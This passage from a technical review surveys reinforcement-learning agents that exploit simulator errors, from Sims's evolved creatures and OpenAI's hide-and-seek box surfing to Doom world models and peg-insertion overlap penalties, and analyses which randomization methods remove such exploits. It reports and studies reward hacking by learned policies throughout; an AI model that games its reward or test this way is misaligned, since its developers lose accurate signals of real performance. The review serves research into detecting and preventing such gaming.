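*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from such experiments, mostly told by the researchers who ran them. The best-known are from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to drive their joints. When he selected for swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. His simulator used a simple Euler integrator, whose errors accumulated during fast motion and gave the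 creatures extra energy.

The spring from the previous section shows why the twitching had to be fast. At 10 radians per second, the spring gained 1% of its energy per step, but at 100 radians per second, with the same time step, its energy would double every step. This is only an analogy, because Sims's creatures used joint torques rather than springs.

When Sims selected for jumping, creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together. In certain positions this triggered an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air. Sims patched both faults, and later creatures moved in ways that obeyed the simulated physics.

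Another of his problems came from the scoring. He scored walkers by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Such creatures would fall over in reality too, so a more accurate engine would not have helped. Instead, he let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells, in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected a collision, and the engine then pushed them out. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum number of cells and changed how the simulator calculated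 its time step. An ordinary robot policy can't alter the time step this way because it can't change the robot's body.

Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment shows how quickly a search can find an error at the extreme end of the available actions. He evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and expected it to take many generations. The programs reached near-perfect scores almost immediately, which made him suspicious. They were applying a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or its pilot, so the program got a perfect score.

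In the video game NERO, released in 2005, players could put up walls to teach evolving robots to walk around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that took them up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the team fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

Fixing one error doesn't always stop a search from exploiting another. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next results violated a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

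These stories show that the problem is old and doesn't depend on any one learning method, but not how common it is. Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for anecdotes and chose the best of 90 submissions, so uneventful experiments were left out.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-documented case in reinforcement learning is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), which trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in an arena simulated with MuJoCo. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers could not move and neither team earned or lost anything, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

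The experimenters randomized the game heavily. Each episode had 1 to 3 hiders, 1 to 3 seekers and 3 to 9 movable boxes of varying shape, in a new arrangement of walls and rooms. There were always two ramps. Agents could push themselves around, grab objects and lock them in place, but they received no direct reward for touching anything. Strategies appeared in this order:

| Stage | Episodes so far | New behaviour |
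|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Early training | Hiders flee and seekers follow |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together into a shelter |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers use a ramp to get over the shelter's walls |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before they build |
| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the shelter and jump in |
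| Surf defence | Later | Hiders lock the boxes as well |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. In box surfing, a seeker drags a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves, and the box moves with it.

This works because of how the environment moves its agents. A real person who stands on a box and pulls at it goes nowhere, because every force on the box comes with an equal and opposite force on the person. To move, something has to push against the floor. The simulated agents have no legs or wheels. Their movement action applies a force $F$ directly to the agent, whether or not it is on the ground, and nothing receives the opposite force. If the agent has mass $m$ and holds a box of mass $M$, then apart from friction the two accelerate together at

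$$a = \frac{F}{m + M}.$$

MuJoCo probably computed this motion correctly. The error was in a simplification the developers made on top of the engine, and it was harmless on the ground.

The formula also shows why new layouts did not remove box surfing. A heavier box slows the pair down and a different arrangement of rooms changes the route, but the movement rule was the same in every instance, and every instance had the two ramps and at least three boxes. Box surfing therefore worked across the whole training distribution, and domain randomization rewards strategies that do so.

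Box surfing appeared even in the most varied versions of the game. Baker and colleagues repeated the training with less randomization. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when they fixed the number of agents, the number of boxes and the boxes' shape. Without walls, only four stages appeared, and only two when they also reduced the other variation. Removing the walls also changes the game and makes it harder to build a shelter, so this isn't a clean test of randomization. Still, it counts against the idea that more variation of this kind would have prevented the exploit.

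The long gap before box surfing fits the slow start of the small model above. Seekers already knew how to climb ramps and were missing only the last part of the sequence, but learning it took another 270 million episodes. Box surfing was also easy to miss in the statistics because it only slightly increased box movement.

The hiders eventually countered it by locking every box, but the rule stayed in place. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked them all.

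Hiders also found a loophole at the edge of the arena. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders could always win by running away for ever, until the researchers prevented this. In the published version, an agent receives a reward of −10 if it strays too far outside an 18-metre square. Running away works without any error in the physics, as long as the floor is open and the reward doesn't depend on distance.

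Other exploits did depend on contact. In a blog post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI showed hiders that used the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers that launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The launch looks like depenetration, though that is a guess. Random walls gave the agents many corners and angles to try, and the same engine resolved every contact.

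Muratore and colleagues use hide-and-seek agents as their example of learners that are free to exploit their simulator. They consider such exploitation interesting in a simulation-only study but highly undesirable if the policy is meant for a robot.

### Training success on implausible objects

A developer might hope to notice a bad simulator because policies fail to learn in it. Pham's thesis on articulated objects, which have moving parts such as lids and drawers, gives good reason to doubt this. Libraries of 3D models usually describe an object's shape and joints, but not its masses, friction or damping. Pham compared four ways of filling in these values for nine objects:

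- GenSim2 assets, which people had prepared by hand, with the simulator's defaults for anything they had left out.
- A single estimate from a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text.
- A weighted average of 25 such estimates.
- Asset2Sim, Pham's own method, which corrects the model's estimates with feedback from the simulator.

For each version, Pham trained a policy for a simulated robot arm with the same algorithm, the same form of reward and the same amount of training. The success rates, in percent, were:

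| Task | GenSim2 | Single estimate | Average of 25 | Asset2Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a bag's handle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Closing a box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Closing a cabinet drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Folding a laptop | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pressing a stapler | 0 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Closing a microwave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Closing a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Closing a trashcan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
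| Closing a toilet lid | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 11 | 11 | 46 | 98 |

On the cabinet, every policy succeeded every time, but only the Asset2Sim drawer behaved like a real one. The GenSim2 drawer resisted being closed, and the other two bounced or oscillated after contact. The policies overcame this by pushing repeatedly. Five people who operated the simulated robot by hand rated the realism of the Asset2Sim cabinet at 8.6 out of 10 on average, and the other three at 3.4 to 3.8.

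Pham also tested three policies that other groups had trained on data from real robots, but not in these simulations. They succeeded in only 1 of 45 attempts on the three unrealistic drawers, but averaged 27% on the Asset2Sim drawer and 47% on a real cabinet. Some of the difference may come from how the simulated scenes looked, and each policy had only five attempts per drawer. But it seems likely that the reinforcement learning policies had learned a technique that the unrealistic drawers required.

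Pham describes this as agents exploiting simulator artifacts, but by the definition used here it is a borderline case at best. The policies had learned to compensate for the bouncing, a fault that made the task harder. They would presumably earn at least as much if someone fixed the drawers, so their return didn't depend on the error as the shove's does. Either way, a developer who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that the drawers were fine.

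The suitcase is perhaps more worrying, with a success rate of 100% and a realism score of 0.6 under the averaged estimates. When Pham ran one of the pretrained policies on it, the lid fell shut abruptly at the start, which would make a closing task very easy. The policy trained with reinforcement learning may not have succeeded this way, because Pham set the starting positions by hand for those runs and checked the results for trivial solutions.

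Outside Asset2Sim, six of the 27 combinations of object and method reached 100% success, and people rated four of those six below 4 out of 10 for realism. Success in training therefore shows little more than that the policy found some way to earn the reward in that simulator. A failure can be more informative, because if the same training works on another version of the object, the object's parameters are a likely cause. But even this inference is unreliable, since the policy for the averaged stapler succeeded far less often than the policy for the Asset2Sim one, although people rated the averaged stapler more realistic, at 5.8 against 4.2.

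Pham's reward already guarded against one artifact by counting a joint's progress only while the gripper was near the object. A lid that drifted shut while the arm was elsewhere would earn nothing from this part of the reward. This safeguard doesn't affect a drawer that springs back under the gripper.

Even a successful real-world test can leave a shared artifact undiscovered. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy that learned to steer a small aircraft to virtual targets. The equations of motion in its training environment contained an extra term, $-\omega_b \times v_b$, where $\omega_b$ is the aircraft's rate of rotation and $v_b$ its velocity. The term worked against the aircraft whenever it turned. For an aircraft flying at 15 metres per second and turning at 1 radian per second, for example, it would be an acceleration of one and a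 half times gravity.

This artifact gave the policy no free motion and, if anything, made turning harder. The policy still adapted to it, and scored higher in the faulty environment than in the corrected one. It also flew the real aircraft well enough to intercept stationary virtual targets, and the developers found the bug only after those flights. They accepted the lower performance rather than retrain the policy, so that their results stayed comparable.

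## Which artifacts randomization removes and which it leaves

The fixed-wing aircraft policy trained with the same extra term in every episode, so averaging over different winds or masses could not have cancelled it. Averaging only cancels errors that differ from one instance to the next. To see why, split the simulated return of a policy with weights $\theta$ in instance $\xi$ into three parts:

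$$J(\theta, \xi) = J_{\text{real}}(\theta) + B(\theta) + \varepsilon(\theta, \xi), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\varepsilon(\theta, \xi)\right] = 0.$$

$J_{\text{real}}$ is the policy's real return. $B$ is a bonus common to all instances, equal to the average amount by which the simulated return exceeds the real one, and it can be negative. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is an error that varies by instance and averages zero. This split is always possible, so it assumes nothing about the simulator.

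Over $n$ training instances, the policy's average return is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i) = J_{\text{real}}(\theta) + B(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon(\theta, \xi_i).$$

The last term typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the bonus doesn't depend on $n$. With enough instances, training therefore favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{real}} + B$, which may not be the one with the highest real return.

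If every policy received the same bonus, the best real policy would still rank first in simulation. A worse policy can outrank it if the worse policy's bonus is larger. Muratore and colleagues' review cites a 2010 hypothesis by Koos and others that the best solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena. This would mean that a search for high simulated return tends to find policies with a large $B$.

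### How common an artifact has to be

Suppose the peg task has only two possible policies, with invented returns. The honest policy lines the peg up properly and earns 0.8 in every instance and in reality. The exploit shoves the crooked peg through the wall. It earns 1.0 in instances where the engine lets the peg through and 0.1 everywhere else, including in reality. If the artifact exists in a share $p$ of instances, the exploit's average return is

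$$1.0\,p + 0.1\,(1 - p) = 0.1 + 0.9\,p.$$

The exploit's average return is $0.1 + 0.9p$, where 0.1 is its real return and $0.9p$ is its bonus. This exceeds 0.8 once $p$ is above 7/9, or about 78%. At $p = 0.9$, the bonus makes up 0.81 of the average return of 0.91.

Randomization can therefore defeat an exploit without removing the artifact everywhere. In this example, it only has to make the shove fail in more than 22% of instances. Randomizing ordinary parameters is sometimes enough. Randomizing the damping up to 10% removed the energy gain from about half the instances of the spring simulated with explicit Euler, which would be enough to defeat an exploit with the returns above. Varying the mass would not have helped with the can that PhysX threw out of its basket, because the can flew out about as often when it was ten times heavier.

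The threshold depends on what else the policy could do. If the honest policy earns $h$, and the exploit earns $e$ with the artifact and $f$ without it, the exploit wins when

$$p > \frac{h - f}{e - f}.$$

Early in training, careful insertion might earn only 0.5, which would make the threshold 44%. A policy could learn to shove at that stage and rarely try anything else afterwards, though careful insertion would eventually have earned more.

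### Policies that recognize the instance

The calculation so far assumes that a policy behaves the same way in every instance. A policy with memory doesn't have to. It could press the peg lightly against the wall, observe whether the peg sinks in, and then shove only where that works. If the test costs nothing and never fails, its average return is

$$1.0\,p + 0.8\,(1 - p) = 0.8 + 0.2\,p,$$

which beats the honest policy at any share above zero.

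| Share of instances with the artifact | Honest policy | Exploit without memory | Policy that recognizes the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test doesn't have to be very accurate either. If the policy shoves by mistake in a fraction $q$ of the instances without the artifact, it loses $0.7q(1-p)$ on average. When half the instances have the artifact, the policy still gains more than it loses as long as it makes this mistake in fewer than 29% of the instances without it.

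Such a policy can still work on a real robot. The real peg doesn't sink into the wall, so a policy that tests for sinking will insert the peg properly and earn 0.8. It fails if it has learned to use some other sign. For example, if the artifact mostly appears in instances with low friction, the policy might shove whenever the block is slippery, as some real blocks are. When every instance contains the artifact, training never rewards the policy for testing, so there is no incentive to keep proper insertion as a fallback.

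Experiments have given conflicting results on how much a policy benefits from memory. In the puck experiment by Peng and colleagues, the randomized policy with memory succeeded more often on the real arm than the one without. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, mostly found the opposite. They used MuJoCo to train policies for a seven-joint arm on three tasks: reaching a point, pushing a puck, and tilting a plate so that an object slid to a goal. With domain randomization, the memoryless policy succeeded in 62% of real reaching trials and the policy with memory in 14%.

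The most suggestive result comes from the sliding task of Valassakis and colleagues, where the policy with memory succeeded in 68% of trials in the randomized simulator and the memoryless policy in 40%. Neither ever succeeded on the real arm, but the policy with memory let the object fall in about 85% of trials, while the memoryless one never did. Memory may have helped the policy exploit the simulator's errors, although ordinary specialization would produce the same results. The researchers suggest that the episodes were too short for a policy to learn much about the particular environment it was in, or that the policies with memory needed more tuning.

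They also tested two methods that identify the instance explicitly. One estimated the simulator's parameters from recent motion, with average errors of 11 to 13% of each parameter's range. The other made a short probing movement and summarized the result in ten numbers, but these numbers hardly distinguished three very different sets of parameters. Different combinations of parameters can produce the same motion, so no method could always tell them apart. An artifact might be easier to recognize than a friction coefficient, though, because a peg sinking into solid metal is a fairly clear sign of one.

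### The bias that more instances remove

Training on only a few instances adds another risk, because the artifact may be overrepresented in them by chance. Suppose the artifact exists in half of all possible instances, so the memoryless exploit should do worse than the honest policy on average. If a developer trains on five instances, there is a 19% chance that at least four contain the artifact, which makes the exploit look better than the honest policy. With 50 instances, the chance that the exploit looks better is about 1 in 22,000.

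Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. For $n$ instances it is

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i)\right] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right].$$

The first term is the return that the best policy for a sample of $n$ instances gets on that same sample, averaged over all possible samples. The second term is the best average return that a single policy can get over the whole distribution.

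The bias can't be negative, by Jensen's inequality. Let $\theta^*$ be the best policy for the whole distribution. On any sample, the best policy for that sample scores at least as high as $\theta^*$. The second term is the average score of $\theta^*$ over all samples, so the first term is at least as large.

A similar argument shows that the bias never grows as $n$ increases. Leaving out one instance at a time from a sample of $n+1$ gives $n+1$ samples of size $n$. For any fixed policy, the average return over the full sample equals the mean of its average returns over the smaller samples. The best policy for the full sample is a single policy used on all the smaller samples, so it can't have a higher average return than the best policies chosen separately for each.

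In the peg example, if half of all instances have the artifact, the bias is 0.1 for one training instance, 0.05 for two and about 0.009 for five. If every instance has the artifact, the bias is zero for any number of training instances. The exploit then earns 1.0 both on any sample and over the whole distribution, although its real return is still 0.1.

This happens because both terms of the formula are simulated returns. Both include the full bonus $B$, so only the instance-specific error $\varepsilon$ makes them differ. A developer could therefore measure a bias of almost zero for a policy that fails completely in reality.

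The paper's illustration makes the same assumption. A person sits in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, and chooses how far to stretch its spring to fly as low as possible on average. When the choice was based on 30 sampled planets, the bias was about 0.9 metres. But the planet is always Mars or Venus, with the same probabilities used to draw the sample.

Muratore and colleagues turned the idea into a test for when to stop training:

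1. Train a candidate policy on a set of random instances.
2. Draw several fresh sets of instances and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Compare the candidate with each reference policy, on the instances that the reference policy trained on and with the same random starting positions and noise.
4. Estimate an upper limit for how much return the candidate loses. If the limit is too high, start again with more instances.

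The tests used two real machines: a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained without randomization solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies trained with randomization mostly worked. This is good evidence that randomization helps with uncertain parameters, but it is little evidence about contact artifacts, because the simulators were equations of motion for these particular machines and had no general contact solver for a policy to exploit.

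All policies lost more return on the cart than on the plate. Muratore and colleagues attribute this to effects missing from their model, such as wear on the plastic gear that drove the cart. They also acknowledge that their estimate assumes the training distribution covers the real machine, which nobody can guarantee.

### Varying what the policy should not rely on

Adding more simulator instances doesn't remove an artifact they all share, so the randomness has to change the artifact itself. This idea is nearly as old as the modern use of noise in simulation. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved policies for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They built their simulator from careful measurements of the robot's motors and sensors, and ran it with no noise, the real robot's level of noise, or twice that level. They did five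 evolutionary runs at each noise level for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp.

The match between simulated and real behaviour depended on the noise level, and it was very good when the noise was realistic. The evidence is modest because the experimenters judged the match by eye, and they pointed out that the Khepera was easier to simulate than most robots. The simulator advanced in coarse steps of 100 milliseconds, an artifact shared by every run, and Jakobi and colleagues expected noise to moderate some of the effects of these steps. A policy could have learned to rely on the timing of the steps, and noise would have made that timing less dependable.

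A policy can also come to rely on noise. Suppose a simulated robot gets stuck facing a corner, with equal readings from its left and right sensors. Strong sensor noise soon makes the readings unequal, and the robot turns away. Evolution would then not select for policies that can deal with corners, and a real robot with less noisy sensors might stay stuck.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, developed a more systematic approach. It divides a simulation into features that the behaviour should depend on, such as the distance to a wall, and everything else, which exists only because of how someone wrote the simulation. The procedure is roughly this:

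1. Model the features that the behaviour needs, and vary them a little so that the policy tolerates small inaccuracies.
2. Vary everything else from one trial to the next, so strongly that a policy that relies on it can't succeed consistently.
3. Select the policies that succeed reliably across trials.

If the amount of noise also changes from trial to trial, a policy can't rely on the noise either.

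The review by Muratore and colleagues quotes Jakobi's conclusion that if a policy succeeds reliably under such conditions, "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" the simulation is. For the peg task, this would mean varying what happens when the peg sinks deep into the wall. The engine could push it onward in some episodes, push it back in others, and end the episode in others. If the peg got through in less than 78% of instances, shoving would do worse than the honest policy. A developer could also vary many such details at once by mixing physics engines.

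The conclusion depends heavily on the second step. Jakobi recommended minimal simulations, each written for a single behaviour, and the person who writes one may well be able to list everything in it that has no counterpart in reality. A general physics engine is much larger, and developers often discover an artifact only after a policy has exploited it. An artifact that nobody thought to vary stays in every instance of the simulation. If the simulator treats the peg the same way throughout an episode, a policy with memory can also test for that treatment at the start.

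### Random predictions in a learned simulator

An experiment with the video game Doom gives the clearest measurements of what happens when randomness acts on the artifact. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network on 10,000 episodes of random play to imitate a scene where the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. They then trained a small policy entirely inside this learned simulator and tested it in the actual game. The return was the number of time steps the player survived, up to a maximum of 2,100.

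In early experiments, the policy learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some episodes. In others, its movements made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither is possible in the actual game. The policy received the simulator's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the memory of the game engine.

The simulator didn't predict a single next frame. It gave probabilities for several possible ones and drew one of them at random. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the draw was. At a low temperature the simulator nearly always chose the most probable future, and at a high one it often chose less probable ones. The experimenters trained a policy at each of five temperatures and averaged its score over 100 actual episodes:

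| Temperature | Simulated return | Return in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random player survived for 210 steps in the actual game, so the policies with almost perfect simulated returns had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired, whatever the player did, because the simulator couldn't switch to the less probable futures that contained fireballs. Any policy would reach the maximum score most of the time, so training couldn't distinguish good policies from bad ones. The bonus $B$ was larger for policies that did worse in the actual game.

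At higher temperatures, the simulator sometimes samples unlikely outcomes, so a movement that makes fireballs unlikely no longer reliably prevents them, and the policy has to learn to dodge. At 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, which makes the bonus $B$ negative, and the policy's score in the real game was the highest of the five. At 1.30, the simulated game was too difficult to learn well.

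Finding the best temperature required testing in the actual environment, which is easy with Doom but expensive with a robot. The temperature results may also be fragile, since Wellmer and Kwok (2021) could not reproduce them in *Dropout's Dream Land*.

Wellmer and Kwok randomized the learned simulator itself using dropout, a standard technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during its training. They kept dropout on while the policy trained and made a new random choice at every time step, so the simulator was slightly different each time. In Doom this raised the actual score from 849 to 933. The best temperature had a higher reported score, 1,092, but dropout also works for simulators that don't output probabilities.

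The effect was larger in a car-racing game, where Wellmer and Kwok compared several other ways of adding randomness. A random policy scored −50.

| How the simulator varied while the policy trained | Score in the actual racing game |
|---|---|
| No variation | 399 |
| Dropout, new choice at every step | 625 |
| Dropout, new choice at every episode | 601 |
| Average prediction over ten dropout choices | −56 |
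| Dropout in a simulator that had not trained with it | −43 |
| Small random noise on each predicted state | 455 |
| Two separately trained simulators, switched every episode | 398 |
| Two separately trained simulators, switched every step | −78 |

A policy trained in a single simulator that averaged the predictions of ten randomized simulators drove no better than random. Only training across many simulators and averaging the returns forces the policy to cope with each of them. The gain did not come from accuracy, since the simulator with dropout predicted recorded drives less accurately than the ordinary one, with a test error of 3.57 against 3.10.

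Using two separately trained simulators gave no benefit. Wellmer and Kwok's explanation is that the policy used the simulator's internal state as an input, and each network represented that state differently. Another possible explanation is that the simulators shared some errors, because both had learned from the same recordings.

In Doom, changing the dropout at every step also worked better than changing it at every episode, scoring 933 against 786. Wellmer and Kwok attribute this to the far larger number of simulators the policy trained in. The result would also fit the argument about memory, because a policy can't adapt to an instance that lasts only one step. In the racing game, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

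They suspect that the ordinary simulator's errors were easier for policies to exploit. The earlier Doom policies make this plausible, but a better score in the actual game doesn't prove it, because variety can also improve a policy by stopping it from specializing in harmless details of one simulator.

### Random forces

In an ordinary physics engine, developers can disturb the motion at every step without rewriting the solver. Valassakis and colleagues tested this under the name random force injection. They kept all the simulator's parameters fixed and added a random force to the equations of motion:

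$$M(q)\,\dot{v} + c(q, v) = \tau + f_{\text{ext}} + f_{\text{random}}.$$

The left side contains the masses and the effects of motion and gravity for positions $q$ and velocities $v$. On the right, $\tau$ is the motor torques and $f_{\text{ext}}$ is external forces such as contacts. The random forces acted on the joints and on loose objects, changed at every time step, and averaged zero. Tuning the 7 to 13 force ranges took a few hours, while tuning the 31 to 67 parameters of ordinary domain randomization took several days.

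The success rates below are for the memoryless policies. Each policy was tested in simulation with the same kind of randomization used in its training. The real-world rates come from 21 trials for reaching, 21 for pushing and 7 for sliding.

| Training | Reaching, simulated / real | Pushing, simulated / real | Sliding, simulated / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 100% / 19% | 100% / 19% | 100% / 0% |
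| Domain randomization | 99% / 62% | 55% / 33% | 40% / 0% |
| Random forces | 100% / 86% | 100% / 81% | 78% / 14% |
| Random forces and sensor noise | 99% / 71% | 64% / 38% | 56% / 0% |

Random forces did best on all three real tasks, although the evidence for sliding is weak, with only one success in seven trials. Valassakis and colleagues conclude cautiously that random forces are at least as good as domain randomization when developers have little time for tuning. They allowed at most two adjustments after training, and domain randomization might have caught up if they had allowed more.

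For shared artifacts, random forces have one clear advantage over changing mass or friction at the start of an episode. They make tricks that require a precise position or a delicate contact unreliable, because the next disturbance may spoil the trick and the policy can't predict it from what it has observed. But the engine still computes every contact in the same way. A hard shove on the peg would overcome small random forces, and the seekers in hide-and-seek could still surf on boxes, since a few random pushes don't change the rule that lets them move while standing on a box. Stronger forces might stop such tricks, but they would also make legitimate insertion harder. *Crossing the Gap* measured only how well the policies transferred and did not look for exploits, so it doesn't show which artifacts random forces remove.

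### An effect missing from every instance

Randomization also leaves an error in place when a parameter's range doesn't include the real value, or when the parameter isn't randomized. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Lenovo's six-legged robot Saturn Lite. Developers usually randomize a joint's inertia, motor strength and viscous friction, which grows with speed. They usually leave out static friction, which a motor must overcome before the joint moves. With a policy trained using the usual randomization, the real robot could walk backwards but fell when it tried to walk forwards.

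They modelled static friction as a constant torque $b$ that always opposes the joint's motion:

$$I\ddot{q} + c\dot{q} = \tau - b\,\operatorname{sign}(\dot{q}),$$

where $q$ is now the angle of one joint, $I$ its inertia, $c$ its viscous friction and $\tau$ the motor torque. They measured $b$ on one of the robot's lower-leg motors and on the equivalent motor of the Go1, a widely used four-legged robot. It was about nine times larger on Saturn Lite, or 0.98% of the maximum torque against 0.13%. Much of the difference came from waterproofing, because removing the sealing rings reduced the static friction by 70%.

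Every instance gave the policy joints that move too easily, so this advantage belongs to $B$. Varying the viscous friction doesn't help much, because viscous friction disappears when the joint is still, which is when static friction matters most. The policy wasn't necessarily exploiting an artifact, though. Joints with very little static friction do exist, and the same training might well have worked on the Go1, so the case is closer to the gentle push on a dry block than to the shove through metal.

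Adding the missing friction to the simulator was difficult. When Hu and colleagues used the measured value, the robot stood still throughout training, probably because the small random movements of an untrained policy weren't enough to move the joints. When they increased the friction gradually, the resulting policies made the real robot tremble badly. They finally drew the friction at random from between zero and 1.2 times the measured value, so that some episodes had friction low enough for the policy to learn and others had friction as high as on the real robot.

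With this range, the robot walked steadily and climbed stairs. The policy estimated its instance from the last ten time steps. Recognizing the instance was useful here because the varied quantity was physical and the real robot's value fell within the range.

Testing in another simulator, Webots, would have led the developers to choose the wrong policy. The policy trained without static friction performed best there. The policy that later worked on the real robot still managed the stairs in Webots, but it jittered and jumped.

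## Keeping the policy away from the artifact during training

Hu and colleagues could repair their walking simulator because they knew which effect it lacked and could measure it. With contact errors, developers often know only a symptom, such as two overlapping parts. They may not be able to remove the cause, but they can measure the symptom in every episode and reduce the policy's reward when it appears.

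### Discounting returns that come with overlap

*IndustReal* did this for a robot arm that learned to insert pegs into holes, with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres. Its simulator advanced 120 times per second, so a peg moving at 12 centimetres per second travelled a millimetre between steps, about twice the clearance. The developers considered some overlap unavoidable in a simulator this fast, and their answer was a "simulation-aware policy update". For each episode, a program measures how deeply the peg and the hole's walls overlap:

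1. Sample 1,000 points on and inside the peg's mesh, the surface model that the simulator uses for its shape.
2. Place these points relative to the socket, the part with the hole.
3. For every point that lies inside the socket's material, compute the distance to the nearest surface.
4. Return the largest of these distances, $d$.

Two rules then change what training does with the episode's return $R$. If $d$ is more than 1 millimetre, training discards the episode. Otherwise it replaces the return with

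$$R' = R\left(1 - \tanh\frac{d}{\epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how quickly the return falls with depth. (The main text uses the deepest overlap here, but a table in the appendix calls $d$ the mean.) If $\epsilon$ were 1 millimetre, an overlap of 0.1 millimetres would leave 90% of the return, 0.5 millimetres would leave 54%, and 0.9 millimetres would leave 28%.

In the earlier peg example, a successful shove earned 10 and the best ordinary push earned 4. With an overlap of 0.9 millimetres, the weighting would reduce the shove's return to 2.8, so training would favour the ordinary push. The weighting discourages overlap only when returns are positive, because multiplying a negative return by a number below 1 raises it.

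A shove with a deeper overlap is discarded, so it has no effect on training. The policy isn't directly trained to avoid the shove, but the shove becomes rarer as training makes other actions more likely. Discarding also removes genuine attempts that overlap deeply by accident. If most early episodes overlap deeply, little data remains to learn from.

The developers trained policies with neither rule, with each rule alone, and with both. They tested each policy in simulation with five random seeds of 1,000 trials each, and counted successes under several limits on overlap, from 0.5 millimetres to no limit. With both rules, the success rate was between 84.9% and 87.6%, depending on the limit. In the other three conditions, it was at most 40% both under the strictest limit and with no limit.

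This difference is large, but it doesn't quite fit the idea that the rules stopped a successful exploit. A policy that had learned the shove would succeed often when every success counted and rarely when only clean insertions did, but the policy without the rules did badly on both measures. It may have collected reward for getting close to the goal while overlapping the socket, or the overlaps may have made learning harder. It is also unclear why either rule alone helped so little. The five seeds varied only the tests, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

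The check covers only the peg and the socket, so it would miss a gripper finger that sinks into the peg. It also compares one pair of positions at a time, so it misses an overlap that appears and disappears between checks.

### What the real robot tests can show

The *IndustReal* experiments can't show whether the rules add anything to ordinary domain randomization. The developers randomized the starting positions and added up to 1 millimetre of observation noise, but kept masses, friction and other dynamics fixed because they were confident in their model of the robot.

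In 600 real-world trials, the system succeeded 83 to 99% of the time, depending on the task. The 99% rate was for picking up pegs, using a policy the developers had trained without the penetration rules. The insertion policy, trained with those rules, succeeded in 83% of 120 trials. Most incomplete insertions failed because the part wedged in its socket.

Even the 83% can't be credited to the penetration rules alone, because the insertion policies also used a reward based on how well the two shapes aligned and a curriculum that gradually removed the easiest starting positions. With all three methods, success in simulation was 88.6%. Success fell to between 2% and 54% when the developers based the reward on other distance measures, and to 67% without the curriculum.

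On the real robot, they also added up the policy's successive movement commands, so that small errors from friction and gravity didn't leave the arm short of its target. They compared real performance with and without this method, and did the same for artificial damping in the simulator. They reported no such comparison for the penetration rules, so the effect of those rules on real performance is unknown.

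### Later assembly systems

In *AutoMate*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024) kept a reward term that penalizes simulation error, but they also removed one source of overlap between parts before training. They wanted to use 100 pairs of parts from an existing collection, where most of the models overlapped even when correctly assembled. For each pair, they put the plug in its final position and moved its surface points until there was a gap of half a millimetre all round.

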